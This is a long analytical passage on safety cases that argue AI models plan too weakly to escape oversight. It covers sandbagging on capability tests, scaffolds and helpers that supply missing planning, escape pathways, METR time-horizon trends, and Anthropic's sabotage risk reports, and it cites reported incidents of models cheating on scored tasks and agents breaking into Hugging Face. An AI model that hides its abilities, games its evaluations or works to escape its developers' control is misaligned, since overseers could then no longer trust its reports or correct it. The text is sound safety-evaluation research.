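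Fine-tuning on demonstrations can also teach a model the wrong method. Clymer and colleagues limit their endorsement to strategies that appear in the training examples. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that is poor at solving physics problems with equations but very good at simulating them on a computer. If all the demonstrations use equations, fine-tuning will steer the model away from its better method, and the test will understate its ability. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on long lists of Tower of Hanoi moves might become less likely to write the short program that solves the puzzle.

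The demonstrator has to be at least as good at planning as the model would be if it tried. For a block puzzle, planning software can generate as many perfect solutions as needed. For strategic planning, no one has a collection of successful plans for deceiving a security team over several months, and second-rate examples could teach a strong model to plan like a mediocre person. Examples from a model that was already sandbagging would be even worse.

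Long demonstrations also require a lot of skilled labor. A thousand examples of a 40-hour task would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of work for one person. Developers will therefore have the fewest demonstrations for the long tasks that matter most to the argument. The evidence that a handful of examples can be enough comes mainly from much shorter tasks.

Fine-tuning also relies on the model being unable to resist it. In theory, a model could adjust its behavior during training to protect its concealed abilities, which researchers call gradient hacking. Balesni and colleagues think this may be far beyond current systems. For now, the trouble with demonstrations is a much more practical concern.

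### Whether a heavily trained model could be hiding its skill

Someone defending premise 4 can point out that developers already train their models intensively on some of the relevant tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A model that held back on programming tasks would keep missing rewards, and whenever it did try properly, training would make it more likely to do so again. If it gave its best effort in only one attempt in a hundred, a million attempts would still produce 10,000 good examples to reinforce. After this much practice, a poor result probably means that the model can't do better. Anthropic's statements on this are covered in *How AI developers have used the argument in their risk reports*.

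This reply is good for software work. Developers have huge numbers of programming tasks, and a computer can score each attempt within minutes by running the code. They also have a strong commercial reason to get the best performance they can. But the reply fails if the model never tries its best method during training, or if it works hard in training and holds back only when it recognises a safety test. A developer can look for this selective holding back by comparing the model's performance on safety tests with its performance on ordinary work of similar difficulty. If a model routinely repairs large programs for customers but can't manage a 20-step task in a safety test, the developer should suspect the test result.

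Strategic planning provides much less feedback for training. A scheme to win over an organisation's staff might take months to succeed or fail, and nobody could be sure which step decided the outcome. Developers can't run it a million times, and they have good reasons not to run the most relevant versions at all. A model may therefore have had little direct practice, and a low score could mean that nobody has yet drawn out an ability it already has.

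A model may gain some strategic planning ability through training for other purposes, even if developers don't train for it directly. Negotiation exercises, games against other models and long projects with many agents all reward parts of it. OpenAI had trained the research model in the July incident to be persistent and to work with other agents, which unintentionally made it a better attacker. A developer can be fairly confident that its model isn't hiding much skill at fixing code, but has far less reason to believe that a clumsy performance in a simulated deception is the model's best.

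## How scaffolds, tools and other agents supply missing planning

Premise 5 is that no scaffold, tool, person or other AI agent will supply the planning that the model lacks. This premise can fail even if tests have revealed everything the model can do alone. An inability argument therefore has to cover the whole system, which includes the model, its software, its memory and anyone who helps it. If any other part of that system can plan, the model's own weakness may not matter.

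Withholding planning tools doesn't rescue the premise, because classical planners are free to download and a system on an unmonitored server could install one.

### Proposing, checking and revising

Kambhampati's group, which concluded that language models can't plan, also described how to get good plans from them. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* proposes a design in which the model suggests a plan, a set of programs checks it for errors, and the model revises it until the programs find none.

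Suppose that a truck is in Lyon, a package is in Paris and the goal is to get the package to London. Roads connect Lyon to Paris and Paris to London. The loop might run like this:

| Round | Proposed plan | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load the package, drive to London, unload | Fails at the first action, because the truck is in Lyon and the package is in Paris |
| 2 | Drive to Paris, load the package, drive to London | Every action is possible, but the package is still on the truck at the end |
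| 3 | Drive to Paris, load the package, drive to London, unload | Valid |

The model lost track of the truck and then left out the unloading step. It found neither mistake by itself and only had to respond sensibly to specific feedback. Checkers can give feedback ranging from a bare "try again" to a list of every error, and some can also suggest a repair. A bare "try again" in round 1 would not have identified which of the model's three actions was wrong.

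When a model proposes plans and a checker tests them, any plan that passes is correct if the checker's rules are correct, but the model may never propose one that passes. GPT-4 alone solved about 35% of Blocksworld problems. With the checker, the success rate within 15 rounds rose to 82% in Blocksworld and reached 70% in a package-delivery domain. If each of 15 attempts had an independent 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time, so the model probably kept making related mistakes on some problems. In Mystery Blocksworld, which renames the actions, the success rate with the checker was only about 10%, because the model seldom proposed a plausible plan.

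Kambhampati's group avoids having people prompt the model repeatedly, partly because this takes too much of their time. The group also warns of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues. A person who keeps prompting a model until its plan works may be doing the planning for it. That would invalidate a test of the model's planning, but someone who wanted to help a model escape could supply the missing planning this way.

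### Leaving the search to other software

A model can avoid planning by translating the problem into PDDL and passing it to a classical planner. It still has to describe the problem accurately, and GPT-5-mini failed to do so when it gave the planner a corridor of the wrong length. Kambhampati's group also objects that a planner accepts only problems that its formal language can express. Plan checkers are easier to combine than planners, since one can check the budget and another the timing.

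A third method has the model write part of the planner. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked models for heuristics, rules that estimate how far a state is from the goal. The planner always continues from the state with the lowest estimate, so a good heuristic keeps it from exploring many useless states. DeepSeek-R1's heuristic for Blocksworld adds 1 to the estimate for each misplaced block that the goal mentions, plus 2 for every block on top of that block.

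For each of eight domains, the researchers requested 25 heuristics as Python code, tried them on 99 training tasks and kept the best one. They then tested it on 90 tasks that were generally much larger. The largest Blocksworld task had 29 blocks in training and 488 in the test. These are the totals with the same simple planner:

| Source of the heuristic | Tasks solved out of 720 |
|---|---|
| None (blind search) | 120 |
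| Small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 214 |
| Standard heuristic written by people | 243 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 296 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 373 |

DeepSeek-R1's heuristics also beat the best of six standard heuristics, which solved 324 tasks in a much faster planner. The whole study cost about $7 in model fees. A bad heuristic can slow the search but can't make it return an invalid plan. Once the model has written a heuristic, the planner can solve new tasks in that domain without the model.

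With its heuristics and a search program, DeepSeek-R1 solved 52% of the tasks, compared with 44% of a similar set when Corrêa and colleagues later tested it unaided. The differences were larger in some domains and went in both directions. In Blocksworld, the success rate was 73% with the heuristics and search program and 42% unaided, but in Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches, it was 24% with them and 73% unaided.

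The difference may be much larger for models that don't reason at length before answering. Heuristics written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, one such model, solved 41% of the tasks at a cost of 70 cents. GPT-4.1, another, solved under 6% of the later tasks unaided. The comparison is loose, since the models and tasks differ. But a tester who asked only for finished plans could easily have dismissed a model that could write a useful part of a planner.

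### Memory and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

A system can also fail at a long task because it forgets what it has learned. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the test, connects models to the games through a harness, or scaffold.

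OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under different harness settings. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its recent moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI obviously prefers the higher score, but its explanation is plausible, because the official harness made the model work out each game afresh at every move.

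ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on games that it doesn't publish. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
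|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a comparison that spread widely after the launch, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

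Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims a similar jump for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, from an official score of 30.16% to 99.95%. This claim deserves less weight than ARC Prize's tests because it is about the company's own product.

The Provider Adapter harness lets the model keep its own work but adds no planner, so part of what looked like weak planning under the Standard harness was forgetting. A result like this counts against premise 4 if better memory was available when the developer ran its safety tests, and against premise 5 if somebody adds the memory later.

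In another harness, which let it run code, Astra also built its own planning tools, including search algorithms and planners for individual games. For a maze with guards, it started with a navigation program, then added combat rules and a model of the moving patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened. A developer therefore can't assume that a person has to provide the scaffold.

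Anthropic reported a similar finding in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). Opus 4.6 had to write a scaffold that would make a much weaker model, Claude Haiku 3, better at a text-based task. Its best result passed a threshold that Anthropic equates with about eight hours of human work.

### Dividing the work

Splitting up a task gives each agent less to keep track of and makes it practical for agents to vote on each step. The Tower of Hanoi that agents completed without an error takes 1,048,575 moves. An agent that gets each move right 99% of the time would have almost no chance of finishing it alone. If nine such agents voted on every move and their errors were independent, the majority would get the whole sequence right about 99% of the time.

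Someone has to decide how to split the task, and for a puzzle with a known solution, that decision is most of the planning. On less regular projects, an agent can make it. Morph, a software company, describes a setup in which a lead agent assigns work through a shared list. It also reports that 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler for about $20,000. A compiler is unusually well suited to being divided among agents because it already has a precise specification and thousands of tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up much of their work without such a specification.

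### How much a scaffold can add

The best-known attempt to put such gains on one scale dates from 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much more computation a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with an amount of computation *C* performs as well with a scaffold as a model trained with *C*′ does without one, then

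compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

GPT-3.5 in an agent scaffold called LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a set of programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much computation to train, so they judged the scaffold equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in training computation. The scaffold used roughly 80 times the usual computation per problem. On a mathematics test, choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker was equivalent to a more than 26-fold increase in training computation. Most of the techniques they reviewed were equivalent to a more than fivefold increase, and any fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used for the original training.

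These numbers are rough estimates from other people's experiments, and researchers tend to publish results that make their technique look good. A large gain can also just mean that more training hardly helps with that kind of task. The measure doesn't work for many agents, because no amount of training lets a model run code without a tool for running it.

The Opus 4.6 system card describes a more recent test, in which Anthropic asked the model to speed up a kernel, a small program that does the heavy arithmetic in AI training. The best result was 190 times faster than the original with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about 8 hours to reach a 200-fold speed-up and about 40 hours to reach 300-fold, so the experimental scaffold raised the best result from just under a working day of human effort to more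 than a working week. Anthropic wrote that this suggested "some capability overhang constrained by current tooling", meaning ability that its usual setup had not brought out.

The result comes from one task, and both figures are the best of several tries. A computer can time each new version of the code immediately, which gives the model the kind of feedback that makes scaffolds most useful. Anthropic also caught Opus 4.6 using forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test, so speed-ups on such tasks need checking. Even so, the result shows how hard it is to choose a margin of safety. Davidson and colleagues recommend treating a measured ability as a lower bound and adding a buffer for later improvements. A developer who had tested only the standard scaffold and allowed for a doubling would have set too small a buffer.

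Shortly afterwards, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the same model relied partly on the model's limited ability to carry out complex long-term plans (see *How AI developers have used the argument in their risk reports*).

Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether three months of better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Three thought this likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted those five, found that they had misjudged the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported that none of the 16 held either view. Because it followed up only with people who had said yes, the follow-up could lower the number of positive answers but not raise it. Several staff also said that the model had enough "raw power" and that context, tools and scaffolding were holding it back, though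 they expected improvements to take significant effort.

### Plans that no program can check

Scaffolds help most when a program can distinguish good plans from bad ones. Someone has to write that program, or a simulator to replace it, and must know what counts as success. An escape plan might depend on whether a tired security analyst will look twice at an unusual transfer, which no validator can determine. ARC Prize similarly cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

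A language model could play the analyst and criticise the plan. Kambhampati's group accepts model-based critics for style but doesn't trust them to judge correctness. In one of its experiments, GPT-4 had to colour a network so that no two linked points shared a colour. It did worse when it criticised its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct ones and went on to try others. Current models are probably better judges, but a wrong judgement about a security team could end the attempt.

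This limit protects less than it seems to, because many parts of an escape can be checked. Anthropic notes that breaking into web applications is relatively forgiving, since an attacker can test locally and failed attempts have minor consequences. The attacker can perfect the break-in on a copy of the target's software before touching the real system. Planning problems can also be described without PDDL. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes them in ordinary program code, including some that are hard to express in PDDL. Model-written heuristics then guide the search, and in many cases they match the best specialised planners for numeric problems.

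Outside help with the parts of a plan that depend on how people will react has to come from a person or a better model. A practised fraudster could advise a system that knows nothing about deception. A system with money and an internet connection could pay to use another company's stronger model. A claim of weak strategic planning therefore depends on what every available model can do, and on whether those models would refuse to help. Relying on their refusals would make the claim a control argument based on controls that someone else runs.

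### Whether the benefit shrinks as models improve

Later models often do without a scaffold that their predecessors needed. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's published results, Claude Mythos Preview made the kernel 399 times faster with the standard scaffold, nearly matching the speedup Opus 4.6 achieved with the experimental one. In formal planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of its tasks on its own, a larger share than DeepSeek-R1 managed on a similar set with the help of heuristics and a search program.

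A model also has to be good enough to use a scaffold. When the small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote heuristics, 64.5% of them crashed on every training task, compared with 8.5% of the full model's. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often gained more, and that small ones struggled to learn to use tools. For any given task, the benefit is probably greatest for models of middling ability, which can use the help and still need it. Stronger models may need help again on harder tasks.

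The ARC-AGI-3 scores don't settle whether better memory helps less when a model already scores higher. Better memory nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score and raised Astra's, which started higher, by only about 60%, so the benefit seems to shrink when measured as a percentage increase. But it closed almost all of the gap between Astra's score and 100%, and less than a third of the gap for Sol. The comparison is also rough because the two models played different sets of games.

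A shrinking benefit from the scaffold should do little to reassure a developer. If Mythos Preview no longer needs the experimental scaffold to speed up a kernel, the model itself can now do what the scaffold used to add, and its measured ability has risen accordingly. The kernel result also doesn't show how much further Mythos Preview would get with the experimental scaffold, which is the number a developer would need for a safety case.

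## How long a finding of weak planning stays valid

A developer may test a system's planning for a few weeks and then rely on the result for a year or more. Premise 6 requires the result to stay true throughout. Formal planning scores rose so abruptly between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 that earlier scores were little help in predicting the rise. Time horizons have risen more steadily, and METR has reported them in the same unit for models going back to 2019, so they are the best available way to estimate when a finding of weak planning will expire.

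### How fast time horizons have grown

To measure a horizon, METR first times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. These people know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is best thought of as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs.

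In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models, including these:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon in minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
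| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The time horizon of the best models doubled about every 197 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These figures depend heavily on the choice of tasks. With the old set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days rather than 131. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

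In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, according to its post on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). The January values are therefore somewhat too high for the newest models, and growth was probably a little slower than they imply.

For METR's next major update, in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used some much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. According to The Information's account, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

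### From a doubling time to an expiry date

A doubling time turns the inequality behind the argument from weak planning into a date. Let *H* be the measured horizon, *L* the horizon that the easiest open pathway needs and *D* the doubling time. *E* is an allowance for what better elicitation and scaffolds would have added to the test result (see *Why a failed planning test may not show inability* and *How scaffolds, tools and other agents supply missing planning*). If growth continues at the same rate, the finding expires after *T* days, when

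*E* × *H* × 2^(*T*/*D*) = *L*

Solving for *T* gives

*T* = *D* × log₂(*L* / (*E* × *H*))

Claude Opus 4 has a measured horizon of 101 minutes. If a pathway needs a horizon of 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, that is about 24 times the measured horizon, or 4.57 doublings. If better elicitation and scaffolds would have quadrupled the test result, two of those doublings have already happened.

| Trend used | Doubling time in days | *T* in days, *E* = 1 | *T* in days, *E* = 4 |
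|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | 898 | 505 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 | 598 | 336 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | 405 | 228 |

The value of 40 hours for *L* is an assumption made for this example. No experiment has shown what horizon an escape needs, let alone a takeover. But because *T* depends on the logarithm of *L*, even a very demanding pathway adds little time. At the fastest rate, with *E* = 1, *T* is 111 days if the pathway needs a horizon of 4 hours and 699 days if it needs 400 hours. A hundredfold difference in the required horizon therefore moves the expiry date by less than 20 months.

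The doubling time matters more, because *T* is proportional to it. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4's horizon, 58 to 170 minutes, puts *T* between 338 and 476 days at the fastest rate. Switching to the slowest rate adds 493 days.

The release of GPT-6 Astra allows a rough check of these projections, though its horizon and Claude Opus 4's come from different sets of tasks. OpenAI began releasing Astra 469 days after Anthropic released Opus 4. If Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, the best models reached the assumed *L* later than the 405 days implied by the fastest trend but well before the 598 days implied by the middle one. The seven-month doubling time that METR was publishing when Opus 4 came out would have given a date more than a year too late.

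METR's trend compares different models, so *T* estimates how long the finding stays valid for successor models as well as for upgrades of the same one. Claude Opus 4 doesn't improve every three months while its weights stay the same. It would reach the assumed *L* only if better elicitation, scaffolds or outside help multiplied its measured horizon by 24. A finding about an unchanged model can therefore stay valid for longer than *T*, but a developer can't apply it to the next model without new tests. The next model may arrive soon. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra.

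### The chance of success that the estimate assumes

The formula uses the 50% horizon, so *T* marks the day when a model would complete the pathway half the time. A developer might prefer the 80% horizon, on the grounds that a serious escape attempt needs a reliable system. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes figures for GPT-5 on the old tasks that put its 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Using the shorter horizon would add 217 days to *T* at the fastest rate. The 80% figures are also less certain. In its post on modelling assumptions, METR suggests that they should perhaps be about 20% higher, but can't rule out any increase from 0 to 50%.

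The 80% horizon is the wrong choice for a safety case. A developer needs to know when the chance of a catastrophe stops being negligible, which happens long before success becomes reliable. Suppose the developer will tolerate at most a 1% chance that an attempt at the pathway succeeds. A model with a 50% horizon of 101 minutes has a 1% chance of completing a task of about 11 hours if its failure rate is constant. If its failure rate falls as Hamilton estimated (*k* = 0.6), it has the same chance on a task of almost 40 hours. If task length works like an opponent's strength in a contest, it has that chance on a task of 167 hours.

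With the fastest trend and *E* = 1, the finding about Claude Opus 4 lasts 163 days under the first curve and about two days under the second. Under the third, it had already expired on the day of the test. METR's data don't distinguish these curves well enough to justify choosing between 163 days and none.

### Jumps between releases

A fitted trend is smooth, but ability increases in steps as new models are released. When METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its time horizon was about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was two months older. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warns that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact, and quotes a METR researcher who calls the measurement "extremely noisy". Whether the jump is real or the estimate is noisy, a developer faces the same difficulty, because a finding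 that should last another three months on the average trend can be false of the next model.

Even people who follow these measurements closely have underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If the reports about GPT-6 Astra are right, the horizon reached about 40 hours by September.

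Forecasts of hidden planning have been less accurate. *Think Fast*, a study of how long a task models can manage without written reasoning, used data up to April 2026 to predict a 50% horizon of over 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, ran the same tasks on GPT-6 Astra and estimated its horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Anyone who had used the forecast in a safety case that relied on models needing to write out long plans would have expected that weakness to last years longer than it did.

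The doubling time may be shrinking. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that attribution. If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factor, *T* would fall by almost half, though the index doesn't measure time horizons.

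In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise the old pace of progress. The case for a faster trend depends on unreleased models, including three that finished training between July and October 2026. A model can try to escape from its developer's computers before the public has heard of it, so an expiry date based on public releases comes too late for the developer's internal use.

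### Tests that hit their ceiling

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ended. The confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With *L* = 40 hours, the fastest doubling time and *E* = 1, the finding stays valid for another 258 days at the low end of the interval but has already expired at the high end.

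In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A lower bound on the horizon *H* gives only an upper bound on *T*. If the horizon was exactly 16 hours, the best models would reach 40 hours within 117 days. If it was longer, they would get there sooner or had already done so. A test's ceiling can therefore make a finding of weak planning seem valid for longer than it is.

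In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A finding based on *L* = 40 hours would last another 162 days on the lowest figure, but would already have expired on either of the others.

A safety case should choose between these figures based on what the cheating achieved. A model that fools an automatic scorer hasn't done the task, so counting the run as a success overstates its ability to build or repair software. But finding an unintended way around an obstacle also helps a system trying to escape, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed, so counting every such run as a failure could hide the ability that matters most.

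A developer can raise a test's ceiling by adding longer tasks, as METR did in November, but building the tasks and measuring how long people take to complete them requires a lot of skilled work. The new tasks may also change the measured trend. The January revision had already changed the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 by about a fifth.

### Slower progress on real work

The best argument for treating a finding of weak planning as valid for longer comes from work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Since agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, their 50% horizon on this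 work was probably around three hours or less. That is less than a tenth of the horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks, which was a working week.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at higher reliability. He calculates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

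How much slower the growth is depends on the curve used to relate success to task length. If the failure rate stays constant during a task, the rise in OpenAI's success rates implies the horizon doubled about every seven and a half months. If the failure rate falls during a task, or if task length is treated as an opponent's strength, the horizon doubled every 3.8 to 4.6 months, which is not much slower than the 3.6 months reported from METR's update. These estimates also assume that researchers gave their agents similar work in March and October, although people tend to hand over harder tasks as their tools improve.

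A gap in current level adds a fixed amount of time to the estimate, whereas slower growth lengthens all of it. A horizon 33 times shorter adds about five doublings, or 447 days on METR's fastest trend, and Naam notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. But if the doubling time on real work is seven and a half months, every doubling takes more than twice as long as on that trend. Naam's claim about growth therefore matters more to a safety case than his claim about the current gap.

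Neither kind of horizon suits every pathway. Breaking into a copy of a web application, where each attempt gives a clear result, resembles METR's tasks. Finding a way through an unfamiliar company's systems is more like ordinary work, with missing information and unclear goals. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. An average over both kinds of task is a poor guide to a pathway that needs just one of them. A developer also has to express *L* and *H* on the same scale, since an experienced employee may need a tenth of the time that a newcomer does.

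METR's time horizons can't be used to determine when AI systems will stop being weak at strategic planning. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks involved no other agents and that very few had a penalty for mistakes. A system could double its horizon on such tasks many times without getting better at anticipating what a security team will do.

The November update offers some evidence of a lasting weakness in judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But one set of results doesn't show how fast models are improving, so there is no doubling time to put into the formula. Skill at designing tests is also a doubtful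 stand-in for skill at deceiving people.

Growth on METR's own tasks could slow too. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace since 2024 to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizable share of compute spending. The figures reported in November don't show a slowdown yet.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

When a finding of weak planning expires for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can restrict the model, add monitoring or switch it off. None of this works for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The developer can stop offering the weights, but anyone who already has them can keep running and sharing them. The safety case therefore has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

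Users also fine-tune the weights in circulation, connect them to new tools and combine them with other models, so *E* keeps growing after the developer's last test. If such changes doubled an open model's effective horizon every year, a horizon of 101 minutes would reach 40 hours after about four and a half years. By then a developer would probably have retired a model that it served itself, but the open model would still be on thousands of private machines.

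Releasing a model's weights also shortens the easiest pathway. A system on a company's servers has to get its weights past the security staff before it can run elsewhere, but an open-weight model already runs outside its developer's control. It only has to keep a copy running after its user wants it to stop, by paying for hardware and avoiding notice. A developer therefore can't reuse a closed model's estimate of *L* for an open one.

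Someone defending an open release could answer that an old model is unlikely to be the main danger four years later, because stronger models will exist by then and banks, cloud companies and governments may have improved their defences in response. This is a reasonable argument about how much the release adds to the total risk, but making it means giving up the claim that the model is unable to escape. It also relies on improvements by other people. The developer can't guarantee those improvements, and it can't reverse the release while it waits for them.

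## How AI developers have used the argument in their risk reports

Anthropic has used a version of the argument from weak planning in a series of risk reports. Most of the relevant passages are about sabotage, in which a model with broad access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. The pathways Anthropic examines include escape but not takeover, though the company expects any loss of control to come about through sabotage.

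Weak performance on long tasks was the first claim in Anthropic's case in October 2025, but by April 2026 the argument appeared in little more than a few remarks about particular pathways.

### Claude Opus 4 and "tens of minutes"

Anthropic (2025) published its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 five months after releasing the model. It made three main claims:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that require it to act alone for more than "tens of minutes".
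2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone asks it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic based the first claim on capability tests, informal testing inside the company and experience with earlier models. Opus 4 often made clear errors on longer tasks, even in small programming projects, where Anthropic had worked hardest to bring out its ability. It sometimes got two-digit arithmetic wrong, called functions that don't exist and tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. Making up account numbers would make it hard for an escaped model to pay for its servers.

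"Tens of minutes" is roughly consistent with METR's measurements. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 101 minutes, and the 80% horizons it reports are usually four to six times shorter, which would put this model's at about 17 to 25 minutes. But a model with a 50% horizon of 101 minutes finishes an hour-long task more often than not. It is unreliable at such tasks, which is a much weaker finding than that it cannot do them.

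Anthropic needed only the weaker finding because its argument did not rest on inability alone. It expected a model this error-prone to fail visibly, and often enough for staff to notice a tendency towards sabotage and respond. This is a control argument in which weak planning makes the controls more likely to work. It would not apply to a copy of Opus 4 running on an unmonitored server.

In the pilot report, Anthropic is careful about premise 3, that every open pathway needs more planning than the system has shown. It wrote that its evidence gave strong reassurance about pathways that require long, reliable execution without detection, but less about harm from one-off acts. Of nine pathways, it was least able to rule out the model leaking Anthropic's secrets to harm the company. A leak can take a single act, so poor performance on long tasks is little evidence that the model couldn't do it.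 Anthropic also thought this pathway was the furthest removed from direct catastrophe.

The second claim rested partly on three tests of covert behaviour, which come closer to strategic planning than programming tasks do. In SHADE-Arena, the model has to complete a harmful side task while appearing to work only on an ordinary one. In another test, it has to do machine learning research badly on purpose without a weaker model detecting it. In the third, it has to commit a blatant act of sabotage rarely enough to avoid spot checks, but often enough that it happens at least once.

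Opus 4 generally did poorly on these tests, but Anthropic was not highly confident that any of them showed the model's best performance. It had tried a little fine-tuning for SHADE-Arena without success and had made no special effort on the timing test. It thought better prompts might raise the scores noticeably. Premise 4, that the tests drew out nearly the best performance, was therefore weakest for the tests that most resembled sabotage and strongest for software work, which is less directly relevant.

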